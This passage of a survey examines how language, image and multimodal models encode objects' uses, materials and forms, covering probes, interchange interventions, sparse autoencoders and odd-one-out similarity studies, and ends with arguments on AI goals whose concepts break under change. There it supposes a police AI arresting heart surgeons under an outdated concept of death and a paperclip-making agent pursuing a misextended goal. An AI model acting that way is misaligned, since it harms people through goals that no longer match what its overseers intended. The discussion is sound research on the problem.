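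BERT's activations for a word change with the sentence around it. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, used this to predict a word's features in a particular sentence. They fitted a mapping from BERT's average activations for each word to feature norms, which list, for example, that a brush has bristles and is used on hair. Then they applied the mapping to single occurrences of words with two meanings, such as "hose" in a sentence about watering flowers. On one set of norms, the predictions reached an average precision of 0.50, even though they had not fitted the mapping on those words. The score pools every kind of feature, so it doesn't show whether uses were easier to recover than materials.

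Probes could test how a model represents objects that have lost their use. A researcher could apply a probe for "used to hold paper" to the word "paperclip" in a story about an office, then in a story about a world without paper. If the probe's output fell in the second story, the activations would contain some information about the paperclip's use in the story, not only the word's usual associations.

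In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 15 openly available models as reverse dictionaries, which produce a word from its description. They gave each model 24 examples of a description followed by an arrow and the word, then a new description, such as "a small very thin pancake". They recorded the model's activations at the last arrow, just before it would produce "crepe". Probes on these activations predicted 3,645 features with an average F1 of about 0.80. Scores were higher for an object's category and general facts about it than for visual and other perceptual features.

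Definitions of artifacts often mention what they are for, so a probe at the arrow might read a use that was just stated in the description. This can't fully explain the high scores, because probes also did fairly well when the models repeated a word without being given a description. The comparison between broad groups doesn't show whether "used for cutting" is easier to read than "made of metal". Researchers who use such groups often count materials as visual features. Sommerauer and Fokkens, for example, list "made of glass" and "made of cotton" as visual.

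### The same features in text and pictures

If a probe can predict "used for cutting" from the activations of a model trained only on pictures, the information must come from what photographs show, since the model had no text about what a knife is for. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) probed both language models and image models for 278 features of 1,854 objects. For language models, they used the activations for each object's name in ten sentences. For image models, they averaged the activations over photographs of the object. They fitted a separate probe for each feature and corrected for chance by subtracting the F1 expected from guessing, instead of using shuffled labels.

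| Model | Trained on | Average F1 above chance, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 50.1 |
| Gemma 2B | Text | 49.8 |
| Swin-V2 | Pictures only | 47.0 |
| DeBERTa v3 | Text | 45.5 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 44.5 |
| GloVe word embeddings | Text | 39.1 |
| SigLIP before any training | Nothing | 15.4 |

The models trained only on pictures did about as well as the language models, even on functional features. The most likely explanation is that their probes detected an object's form or category, which predicts its use. In the imaginary test above, the probe for cutting detected only metal, yet its score would have matched the best averages in this table. But photographs can also show an object's surroundings, which give an image model some information about the context in which the object is used. The probes for two image models predicted that a tablecloth has four legs,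 probably because tablecloths usually appear on tables.

Oneata and colleagues checked how far categories might explain the probe's scores. For each feature, they measured how completely the objects that have it fall within one broad category, such as food or animals. In most models, this measure correlated with the probe's score at between 0.5 and 0.6. Features that fit a single category therefore tended to be easier to read, in both language and image models.

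Functional features have their own group of scores, but composition is grouped with form and surface, so "made of wood" is averaged with "has four legs". For Gemma, the probe for wood scored 49.7 points above chance and the one for four legs scored 75.7. The group average therefore can't show whether composition is easier or harder to detect than function.

The labels can also be incomplete, because people asked to list an object's properties leave out many that they would accept as true. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, note that people list a long neck for giraffes and swans, but also agree, when asked, that a beer bottle has one. Their participants listed about 20 features per object, but after language models had checked every combination of object and feature, each object had about 700. If a researcher treats every unlisted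 feature as absent, some of a probe's correct answers may be counted as errors.

Oneata and colleagues avoided this by asking GPT-4o whether each object had each of 278 features. For a sample of ten features, GPT-4o accepted 94 to 100 percent of those that people had listed. The researchers didn't report a similar check for features it wrongly added. Labels from one language model may also favour other language models that make the same mistakes.

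A low score may also result from how a researcher extracts the activations. Gemma's average rose from 18.8 points with the first method that Oneata and colleagues tried to 49.8 with the last. The early attempts gave the model isolated words and took activations from its first layer, while the best averaged several later layers over whole sentences. The sentences may mention the feature that the probe is meant to detect, but such hints can't explain much of the score, which fell by only 0.6 points when the researchers told GPT-4o, which again wrote the sentences, to avoid those features.

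Larger models may still represent some aspects of physical make-up poorly. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the reverse-dictionary method to Llama 3 70B. They used its activations to predict people's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed, and the median correlation with the actual ratings was 0.82. When they compared the activations with dimensions derived from people's similarity judgments, the largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape.

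The 52 combinations appear to come from Grand, Blank and colleagues' *Semantic Projection* (2018), which drew a line between the embeddings of two opposites, such as "small" and "large", and measured where each word fell along it. Its 17 features include size, danger and cost, but not use or material. Uses don't fit the method well, since "for cutting" has no natural opposite.

In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 directly for ratings of 4,442 words and compared them with people's ratings. The median correlation was 0.57 on sensory and motor scales and 0.77 on scales such as emotion and imageability. One of the motor scales measures how much people experience something through actions of the hand and arm. This is related to use, but it doesn't identify what an object is used for, since a hammer and a flute could both score highly.

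### Exchanging one attribute and leaving the rest

Even a well-controlled probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues caution that language models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text. An interchange intervention tests this by copying activations from one run of the model into another.

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use cities as an example. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and in a separate run it reads "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher copies part of the activations for Tokyo into the same place in the run about Paris. If the model now answers "Asia", the copied part affects its answer about continents. The researcher then copies the same part into a run where the model reads "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", the copied part has changed its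 answer about the continent without changing its answer about the language.

The part to copy is usually a set of directions in the space of activations, not a set of individual numbers. If the columns of a matrix **Q** are perpendicular directions of length one, the new activations are

**h**_new = **h**_Paris + **QQ**ᵀ(**h**_Tokyo − **h**_Paris).

This replaces Paris's values along those directions with Tokyo's and leaves everything else unchanged. RAVEL scores a choice of directions in two ways. *Cause* is how often the answer about the chosen attribute changes to the other city's, and *Iso* is how often answers about the remaining attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average. Copying more directions generally raises Cause but lowers Iso.

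Huang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing directions in Llama 2 7B, on five types of subject.

| How the directions are chosen | Score on new subjects | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Trained to change the chosen attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Trained to change it and keep the others | 60.1% | 65.6% |

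Probe directions did better than copying everything, but clearly worse than directions found through interventions. A probe for "used for cutting" might therefore find directions that predict the property well but have little influence on the model's answers, or that change several attributes at once.

Some attributes were hard to separate by any method. With all five methods that relied on labels or interventions, changing a city's country also tended to change its language. Language and continent were easier to separate. Layer depth also made a difference, with Iso for a city's country rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 of the model's 32.

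RAVEL includes 563 physical objects but tests only their biological category, colour, size and texture. Texture is at best a clue to what an object is made of, and none of the four attributes describes its use. The closest attribute to use is "duty", which RAVEL tests for occupations. The benchmark provides a method for separating what an object is for from what it is made of, but no results on that distinction.

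### From a tool to its task

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, come closer to use. They tested whether a simple formula could reproduce the way a model gets from a subject to a related fact, such as from Miles Davis to the trumpet. If **s** is the model's activations for the subject, the formula is

**o** ≈ β**Ws** + **b**,

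where **o** is the activations from which the model chooses its next word. To find **W**, they measured how small changes in **s** changed **o** in eight examples of the relation and took the average. The number β corrects for the method's tendency to underestimate how large the changes are.

The researchers tested the formula on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an openly available model from 2021, using only facts the model already answered correctly. For almost half of the relations, the formula gave the model's own answer more than 60 percent of the time. The exceptions they named included the relation between a tool and the task people do with it, and the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J could complete the sentences about tools, but it seems to have used a more complicated calculation than the formula allows.

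This is compatible with the success of linear probes on functional features. A probe for "used for cutting" only has to separate cutting tools from everything else, while the formula has to produce the right task for every tool, so it can fail even if each task is easy to detect on its own.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, they calculated the change in **s** that should produce the new answer, made that change and checked the model's output. The same kind of edit could be tried on tools, for example to make a model complete a sentence about a saw with a hammer's task. But where the formula describes the model poorly, an edit could fail simply because the calculated change was wrong.

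### What sparse autoencoders add

Probes and trained exchanges both start from a property that the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring patterns without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each list of activations **h** as a longer list of features **f**, most of them zero, and then tries to recover **h**:

**f** = ReLU(**W**₁(**h** − **b**₂) + **b**₁),  **h** ≈ **W**₂**f** + **b**₂.

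ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalizes errors in the recovered activations and large values in **f**, which favors representing each object with only a few active features. Huang and colleagues rewrote 4,096 numbers as 16,384 features this way.

Researchers can examine a model's features to see which artifacts it groups together, without first deciding whether use or material is the right basis. If a feature is active for steel knives, ceramic knives, scissors and glass cutters but not for spoons, that would suggest grouping by use, or perhaps by sharp edges. A feature that is active for knives, spoons and foil would suggest grouping by metal. Researchers could then switch the feature off to see whether the model's answers change.

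The method has known weaknesses. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained. A single concept may also split into several features, or a general feature may fail to activate for some examples because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for cutting might not activate for scissors because scissors have their own feature. Switching off the cutting feature would then leave the model's answers about scissors unchanged, even if the model relied on information about cutting.

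In the RAVEL comparison, the sparse autoencoder did about as well as the probe on new subjects and slightly worse on new prompts. Huang and colleagues still had to train a classifier to match its features to attributes. Their autoencoders were also early and fairly small, so better ones may separate attributes more cleanly. For now, it seems safest to use autoencoder features to suggest hypotheses about how a model groups objects, and then test them with interventions.

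### A design for exchanging use against composition

None of the studies discussed here swaps an object's use while keeping its material the same, or the reverse, and then asks the model what kind of object it is. Methods for doing this exist, and the following design adapts RAVEL's method to the paperclip.

Familiar names would cause trouble, because a model that reads "paperclip" already has the answer. The researcher therefore invents a name and describes the object: a *lorp* is a piece of springy steel wire bent into loops, and people make lorps to hold sheets of paper together. Four other descriptions each change one thing:

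- **Use:** people make the same looped steel wire to hang ornaments on branches.
- **Composition:** the wire is springy plastic instead of steel.
- **Composition and grip:** the wire is lead, which keeps its shape but is too soft to spring back.
- **Form:** the steel is a folded strip that still grips paper.

The researcher first has to find directions in the model's activations for use, composition and form. As in the best RAVEL method, intervening on each set of directions should change the model's answer about that property and leave its answers about the other two unchanged. The researcher should train the directions on many other objects whose use, composition and form vary independently, and leave out questions about what kind of thing an object is. Otherwise the directions might encode category membership, which the experiment is meant to explain.

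Next, the model reads the original description followed by a question about lorps. At the word "lorp" in the question, the researcher replaces the activations along one set of directions with those from a run on one of the other descriptions. The questions are:

1. What do people make lorps for?
2. What are lorps made of?
3. What shape are they?
4. Could a lorp hold three sheets of paper together?
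5. Is a lorp a paperclip?

The first three questions test whether the exchange worked. After an exchange of use, the first answer should change to hanging ornaments and the other two should stay the same. If the first answer doesn't change, the model may still be drawing on the original description in its prompt. The researcher could then extend the exchange to the words of the description, if the two texts line up word for word. An exchange that fails these tests provides no evidence about the last question.

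The hypotheses predict different answers to that question:

| Activations exchanged | If intended use decides | If affordance decides | If composition decides | If form decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding paper → hanging ornaments | No longer a paperclip | Still a paperclip | Still a paperclip | Still a paperclip |
| Springy steel → springy plastic | Still a paperclip | Still a paperclip | No longer a paperclip | Still a paperclip |
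| Springy steel → soft lead | Still a paperclip | No longer a paperclip | No longer a paperclip | Still a paperclip |
| Loops → folded strip | Still a paperclip | Still a paperclip | Still a paperclip | No longer a paperclip |

The springy plastic changes the composition but keeps the grip, which avoids the problem with the plastic bags in the mop story. The fourth question checks whether the model's answer is consistent with this.

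A model may well depend on several of these properties, so the researcher should measure how far each exchange moves the answer. One measure is the log-odds, *L* = ln[P(yes)/P(no)]. Suppose the probability of "yes" starts at 0.95, and exchanging the use lowers it to 0.60, while exchanging steel for plastic lowers it to 0.90. *L* would drop by about 2.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so use would have the larger effect. As with Malt and Johnson's rubber sweater, though, a fair comparison would require many uses and materials, preferably with people's ratings of how unusual each one is.

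The researcher should also run the exchange in the other direction, inserting the activations for holding paper into the example of the wire for ornaments and checking whether the model now classifies the object as a paperclip. It might not, since the right use could be necessary for that classification without being sufficient. Exchanging the same number of random directions, or directions for an irrelevant property such as colour, would show how much disturbing the model changes the answer by itself.

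Rewriting the description is a useful comparison for the exchange. If the model stops calling the object a paperclip when the text mentions ornaments, information about use has somehow affected the answer about kind. The exchange tests whether the activations that control the answer about use also control the answer about kind. If rewriting changes the answer about kind but the exchange doesn't, the model may contain another copy of the information about use, or may process it in a way that linear directions can't capture. The tool-to-task result makes the second explanation a real possibility for uses in particular.

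To test what happens when a use disappears, the researcher would add to the original description that all paper has vanished and nobody remembers it. If the model then stops calling the lorp a paperclip, the researcher can train another set of directions for whether anyone can still use an object as intended, and set their values back to those from the version with paper. If the model's answer returns to "yes", that would be evidence that its concept depends on present use. If the model still calls the lorp a paperclip after paper vanishes, the other exchanges would help show which of the remaining properties its concept depends on.

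## What image models and multimodal models encode about objects

A photograph of a paperclip shows its shape and gives clues about what it is made of, but doesn't show what it is for. Probes can still recover functional features from models trained only on pictures, probably because shape and category predict use. Researchers have also studied people, image models, and multimodal models, which take in both text and pictures, without choosing a property in advance. They record which objects each person or model treats as similar, then work out which properties explain the pattern.

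### The odd-one-out method

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. For *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) collected 1.45 million such choices about 1,854 kinds of object. The photographs had no labels or captions.

Their model gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. Each position in the list is called a dimension. The similarity of objects *i* and *j* is the sum of the products of their numbers,

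*S*ᵢⱼ = Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over the dimensions. The probability that a person treats *i* and *j* as the matching pair, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

P(*i*, *j*) = e^(*S*ᵢⱼ) / [e^(*S*ᵢⱼ) + e^(*S*ᵢₖ) + e^(*S*ⱼₖ)].

Here is an invented example with three objects and two dimensions:

| Object | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel knife | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Ceramic knife | 0 | 1.2 |
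| Steel spoon | 1.0 | 0 |

The similarity is 1.44 for the two knives, 1.0 for the two steel objects, and 0 for the ceramic knife and the spoon. Raising e to these powers gives 4.22, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 7.94. The model therefore predicts that 53 percent of people will pick the spoon as the odd one out, 34 percent the ceramic knife and 13 percent the steel knife.

The fitting procedure produces only numbers, and people name the dimensions afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest. Calling two dimensions "metal" and "for cutting" therefore doesn't show that use outweighed composition, since "has a blade" would suit the second dimension equally well.

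To find the numbers, Zheng and colleagues minimized

−Σ log P(observed choice) + λ Σ *x*.

The first term rewards accurate predictions, while the second penalizes large numbers and pushes many of them to zero. The constant λ sets how strong the penalty is. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept 49. A typical object had numbers above zero on 14 of them.

Because of the penalty, the method tends to merge dimensions that are nearly the same, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Suppose that being metal and being man-made go together so closely that each object has the same value on both, *a* for the knife and *b* for the spoon. Together, the two dimensions add 2*ab* to the similarity of the knife and the spoon. A single dimension with the values √2*a* and √2*b* would add the same amount, but its penalty would be 29 percent smaller. An object's use and make-up often go together,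 so a dimension that mixes them may result from the penalty and the choice of objects, and need not mean that people have a single concept that combines the two.

### What the human dimensions contain

The 49 dimensions predicted 63.7 percent of people's choices on new sets of three objects. Always predicting the most popular choice would have been right 67.3 percent of the time, so the model captured most of the agreement in people's choices. In a fuller account published in 2020, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues found that people could give the dimensions coherent names, such as "animal", "tool", "container" and "made of metal", and could estimate a new object's value on a dimension after seeing the values of a few other objects.

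Some dimensions combine use with form. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) label one dimension "tool-related/handheld/elongated". An object could score high on it for any of these three properties, so a long stick might score high without being a tool.

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) expanded the earlier dataset to 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, and the number of dimensions rose to 66. The added data separated some properties that had shared a dimension, such as being a plant and being green. What an object is for and what it is made of might also separate into different dimensions if the dataset included more objects in which the two conflict.

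People may also differ in which properties they rely on. When people saw the same three objects again, they made the same choice about 86 percent of the time, while the best possible prediction from other people's choices was right only about 68 percent of the time. Some participants may have remembered their first answer, because the repeats came after 16 to 20 other trials. Still, the gap could mean that one person consistently pairs the two knives while another pairs the two steel objects. The fitted dimensions would then describe an average that matches neither person well.

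### Predicting the dimensions from verbs

*Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (Lam, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examined how much of this structure comes from what people do with objects. The researchers counted how often each of 2,541 verbs took each object's name as its grammatical object in about three billion words of text. They reduced the counts to 70 patterns of verbs that apply to similar objects, such as "sharpen", "blunt" and "wield".

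Lam and colleagues checked the patterns by using them to rank verbs for each object and comparing the rankings with people's judgments of what one can do with it. On a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is best, the rankings scored 0.88 on one collection of judgments and 0.77 on another, ahead of every alternative they tried, so the patterns do contain information about the actions that objects allow. They then used the patterns to predict the 49 human dimensions.

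| Human dimension | Correlation between prediction and actual values | Verbs most closely linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.82 | serve, eat, cook |
| Made of metal | 0.67 | fit, invent, manufacture |
| Tool | 0.61 | wield, grab, hold |
| Can tie | 0.57 | fasten, tighten, unfasten |
| Made of wood | 0.40 | place, remove, carry |
| Container | 0.40 | empty, fill, carry |
| Elongated | 0.38 | grab, carry, wield |
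| Red | 0.18 | place, call, add |

Lam and colleagues conclude that people represent objects largely through knowledge of how to interact with them. The results for appearance fit this, since verbs predicted redness poorly. But verbs predicted "made of metal" better than "container", although a container is defined by what it does. A high correlation with verbs therefore doesn't mean that a dimension is about use.

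The verbs linked to "made of metal", such as "invent", "manufacture" and "install", don't describe a particular use like cutting or stirring, so the dimension seems to reflect being man-made as well as being metal. Lam and colleagues offer two explanations for why verbs predict dimensions of this kind. The objects may overlap with a category such as tools, or their physical structure may make certain actions possible, as a long, thin shape makes an object easy to grab. On the second explanation, the verbs reflect affordances rather than intended functions.

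### Dimensions in an image classifier

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave an image classifier the same task. They used VGG-16, an older convolutional network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network can't answer questions, so they calculated its choices:

1. They ran the network on 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 objects, and recorded the activations in the layer just before its output.
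2. For any three photographs, they multiplied the activations of each pair together and added up the products, as in the formula for *S*.
3. They counted the pair with the highest total as the matching pair and the third photograph as the odd one out.

They did this for 20 million sets of three and fitted dimensions to the results, using a newer version of the method Zheng and colleagues used. This produced 70 dimensions for the network, compared with 68 when they fitted the 4.7 million human choices in the same way.

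Two experts then rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic (about meaning), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from the network or from people. They agreed on 82 percent of dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, with few mixed ones, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. The share of unclear dimensions was similar, at 7 percent for people and 9 percent for the network. Four other networks also leaned towards visual dimensions.

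The semantic and visual categories don't correspond to what an object is for and what it is made of. "Food-related" and "technology-related" are semantic, but so is "soft", which describes a material. "Round", "green" and "stringy" are visual. The result is good evidence that VGG-16 relies more than people do on what photographs look like, but only indirect evidence about use, because a semantic dimension can reflect an object's category or composition rather than its use.

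Mahner and colleagues also tested what drives each of the network's dimensions. They first fitted a linear formula that predicts an image's value on each dimension from the network's activations, which let them score pictures that weren't in the original set. They then used three methods:

- **Heat maps** marked the parts of a photograph that most affected a dimension's value.
- **Generated pictures** came from an image generator that they adjusted to push one dimension as high as possible.
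- **Edited photographs** changed one property at a time, for example by turning a white toilet black, making bottles more curved or replacing the background behind a manhole.

All three mostly supported the names people had given the dimensions, but the names fitted less well when Mahner and colleagues looked for objects that scored high for the network but low for people, or the reverse. The network's "animal" dimension had high values for cages and mesh and very low values for some animals. Its "string" dimension included thin, curvy things that weren't string. A network's "tool" dimension could look equally convincing if researchers inspected only its top-scoring pictures. To find out whether it tracks tools, they would also need pictures of objects that are shaped like tools but that nobody uses as tools.

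Mahner and colleagues also tested which dimensions affected the choices. For 10 million sets of three, they removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted choice changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed ones mattered more for the network. People and the network sometimes made the same choice for different reasons. A network could therefore pair two knives because of their blades while a person pairs them because both are for cutting, and their choices alone wouldn't show the difference.

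### Dimensions in multimodal language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about models that use language. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about the same 1,854 objects and fitted 66 dimensions to them. The choices came from ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also process images (*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). The dimensions were easy to interpret, with names such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", and they grouped objects much as the dimensions behind people's choices do.

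The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in several regions of the human brain. However, the regions Du and colleagues name are best known for responding to bodies, faces and places, so this match is little evidence of how the models represent what tools are for.

"Human-like" and "mostly visual" may sound like opposite verdicts, but the studies differ in at least three ways:

- **Training:** VGG-16 learned only from photographs and category labels, while both models in Du's study had learned from large amounts of text, which often mentions what objects are for.
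- **Measurement:** Mahner and colleagues calculated choices from activations inside the network, while Du and colleagues collected choices that the models gave as answers. A model that answers questions may draw on information that would hardly affect a simple comparison of its activations.
- **Claim:** Du and colleagues report that the dimensions are interpretable and resemble people's overall, and acknowledge that they aren't identical. Mahner and colleagues also found many interpretable dimensions and a moderate overall correlation of 0.55 with people's similarities. Their objection is that this figure hides differences in kind.

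Several results suggest that training on language accounts for part of the difference. CLIP, one of the networks that Mahner and colleagues tested, learned from pictures paired with captions. It still had a visual bias, but a smaller one. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tried to match each object in a model to the same object in people's judgments, using only the pattern of similarities between objects and not their names. The method matched about 20 percent of objects correctly for the best CLIP models. For models that had learned from pictures without any labels, it did no better than chance on individual objects, but it matched broad categories such as tools and vehicles more often than chance.

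*A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared similarity judgments from versions of GPT-4 with distances derived from people's odd-one-out choices. The models matched people slightly less well when judging pictures than when judging text, even though the people had judged pictures. One possible reason is that models recall what they have learned about an object's use and category more reliably from its name than from a picture.

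Image models may also share more semantic structure than VGG-16 suggests. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 models and measured how often each dimension reappeared in the others. Raters judged 80 percent of the most widely shared dimensions to be semantic or mixed, and found no clear meaning in 78 percent of the least shared ones. Neither the models' design nor the size of their training set explained which dimensions they shared.

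The 2026 results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a dimension can be common across models without mattering much within any of them. When the researchers removed dimensions one at a time, the shared ones contributed no more to a model's similarities than the others. "Semantic" is again a broad label, since raters chose it whenever the top pictures showed the same kind of object or a common concept. If the top pictures were 64 knives, raters would call the dimension semantic whether it tracked cutting, blades or steel.

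### Shape, texture and colour

Research on shape and texture comes closer to separating form from composition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) used the standard conflict test, in which an image combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, and found that the networks tended to name the category that matched the texture. Researchers could increase the networks' shape bias, which improved accuracy and robustness, so the preference for texture was at least partly a result of training. A later study that degraded one cue at a time instead found that convolutional networks rely more on shape, but comparing blurring with distortion at matched levels reversed that result.

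Mahner and colleagues found dimensions for roundness, boxiness and tube shapes in VGG-16, so its activations contained information about form. A network that classifies an image of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may still have encoded the cat's outline.

Models that combine vision and language can do odd-one-out tasks in which the cues conflict. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested a model on sets in which one object had a unique shape and another a unique colour, so either was a reasonable answer. The model nearly always picked one of the two, which shows that it could do the task. Its preferences were fairly consistent with four or more objects. With only three, it favoured shape more strongly, and the difference between its choices for pictures and its choices for text reversed. The researchers found no obvious reason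 for this.

Colour is a poor guide to composition, because plastic can be any colour and steel can be painted. The experiment therefore reveals little about whether the model prefers form to composition. But it raises a concern about the large studies of object similarity, which all use sets of three. If other models also favour shape more in small sets, their odd-one-out choices will make them seem to rely on form more than they do.

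Texture is a better clue to composition, but an imperfect one. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the odd-one-out method to 600 photographs of 200 materials. People's 1.8 million choices produced 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". Even when the pictures showed only materials, people relied partly on colours and patterns that different materials can share. A vinyl floor with a printed wood grain, for example, has the visible texture of wood but is not made of it. An image model that favours texture is therefore responding to how surfaces look, and may encode little about what they are made of.

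### Testing use with the picture held fixed

None of these comparisons varies what an object is for while keeping its form and composition the same. One way to do this is to show a model two objects, name a job, and ask which of their parts correspond for that job. Computer-vision researchers call this functional correspondence. For example, a coin's edge corresponds to a screwdriver's tip when the job is turning a screw, but its flat face corresponds to the side of the screwdriver's handle when the job is holding down a sheet of paper.

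The pictures are the same for both jobs, so a model that matched parts only by appearance would give the same answer twice. If its answers changed correctly, the model must have connected the job with the relevant physical features. Success would be evidence about affordances, not intended function. Coins aren't made to turn screws, and a model could match a coin's edge to a screwdriver's tip without knowing what either object is for.

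Researchers can also test whether a model represents which actions a whole scene allows. A lake allows swimming in summer and, if the ice is thick enough, walking in winter. The lake's outline hardly changes, so a model that used only the scene's layout couldn't distinguish the two cases. This is another test of affordances because swimming and walking depend on whether the water is liquid or frozen.

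Scenes are more useful for studying artifacts when they show whether the object can serve its function. For example, a postbox has the same shape and material in a photograph taken on a busy street as in one taken in a museum. If a model predicts that people can post letters in the first but not the second, it must be using the surroundings. A researcher could then test whether the model labels both as postboxes. Image models can respond to backgrounds for other reasons, so the researcher should also test a control image with a background that doesn't affect the postbox's use, such as a different street.

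### Similarity and membership

For ordinary objects, similarity predicts category membership fairly well. Zheng and colleagues assigned each of 318 objects from 23 categories to the category of its most similar neighbour, and this was correct 84.6 percent of the time. They also tested whether objects closer to the centre of a category were more typical members of it. The correlation was about 0.7 for weapons and vehicles, but only 0.43 for furniture and 0.34 for tools, and the last two were not statistically reliable. Even for people, the dimensions predict typicality less well for tools than for weapons.

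Similarity also depends on the comparison. As Zheng and colleagues note, people might pair a tomato with a lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because both can be thrown. An object's category shouldn't change when the third object in the comparison does. The odd-one-out method deals with this by averaging over many comparisons, but the average depends on which objects the researchers included. A collection with many steel objects would give more weight to distinctions among metals, and one with many knives would give more weight to distinctions among blades.

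Judgments of similarity and category membership can differ even when people compare the same objects. A very good plastic replica of a can-opener may be more like a steel can-opener than an electric one is, even though the electric one opens cans and the replica doesn't. Someone can accept that the replica is more similar and still call only the electric one a can-opener.

Similarity data can still rule out some explanations. If removing every dimension related to composition left a model's choices unchanged, composition would be an unlikely basis for its groupings, at least among the objects tested. Researchers can also use the data to choose which properties to change in a later experiment that tests membership directly.

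A model that takes in only pictures computes the same activations from the same photograph every time. A close-up of a paperclip looks the same whether or not paper still exists, so the model must give the same answer in both cases, whatever it learned in training. Still calling the object a paperclip when no paper exists would therefore not be evidence that the model had learned what paperclips are made of instead of what they are for, because the photograph lacks the relevant information.

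Multimodal models don't have this limit, because text can supply the missing facts. A researcher could show a model a close-up of a paperclip with a caption saying that it lies on an office desk, then the same picture with a caption saying that all paper has vanished. Each time, the researcher would ask whether the object is more like a plastic clamp for holding paper or a wire earring with the same looped outline, and whether it is a paperclip. If the second caption switched the model's choice from the clamp to the earring, but the model still classified the object as a paperclip, the loss of use would have changed its similarity judgments but not its categorization.

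## Arguments about goals whose objects lose their use

Two kinds of change can make it unclear what a goal about paperclips covers, and they raise different problems. The world might change, so that all paper vanishes and paperclips have nothing to hold. Or the agent's model of the world might change, so that the agent thinks in terms of quantum fields instead of atoms, while paperclips still hold paper.

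In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the definition of death to show how a change in the world can break a concept. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police AI with the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons for the "deaths" they cause. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of breakdown model splintering. They propose extending the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. That doesn't settle whether the concept of a paperclip, in a world without paper, should preserve the object's shape or its use.

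Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, doubts that changes in the world and changes in a model are sharply distinct. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he puts them on a continuum from a car painted a new colour to a revolution in physics. He also notes that some old concepts have one clear successor and others have several. "Temperature", for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot things feel.

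Armstrong may be right that one procedure could handle both kinds of change: the agent notices that features that used to occur together no longer do, lists what the concept might now mean, and chooses a meaning. But the agent needs different information to choose in each case. After a change of model, it has to identify its old objects in a new description, whereas if paper vanishes, it may know exactly what every object is and still not know what people wanted paperclips for.

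Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, separates changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context. He argues that when the context changes, an agent should either ignore the change or redefine its goal, depending on which preserves the original intent. He suggests the agent could compare its success rate under each option and keep the better one. For the paperclip maker, this comparison is circular, because its success rate depends on what its goal is taken to mean. A maker that ignores the loss of paper succeeds often if looped wires count, but never if only wires in use count.

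### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers what happens to an agent's goals when its model of its environment changes. Computer scientists call this model the agent's ontology. The agent's utility function assigns each state in the model a number for how desirable it is. If the agent adopts a new model with different states, the function does not apply to them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

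He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has *T*₀ˣ and *A*₀, and the new one has *T*₁ˣ and *A*₁. The method has three steps:

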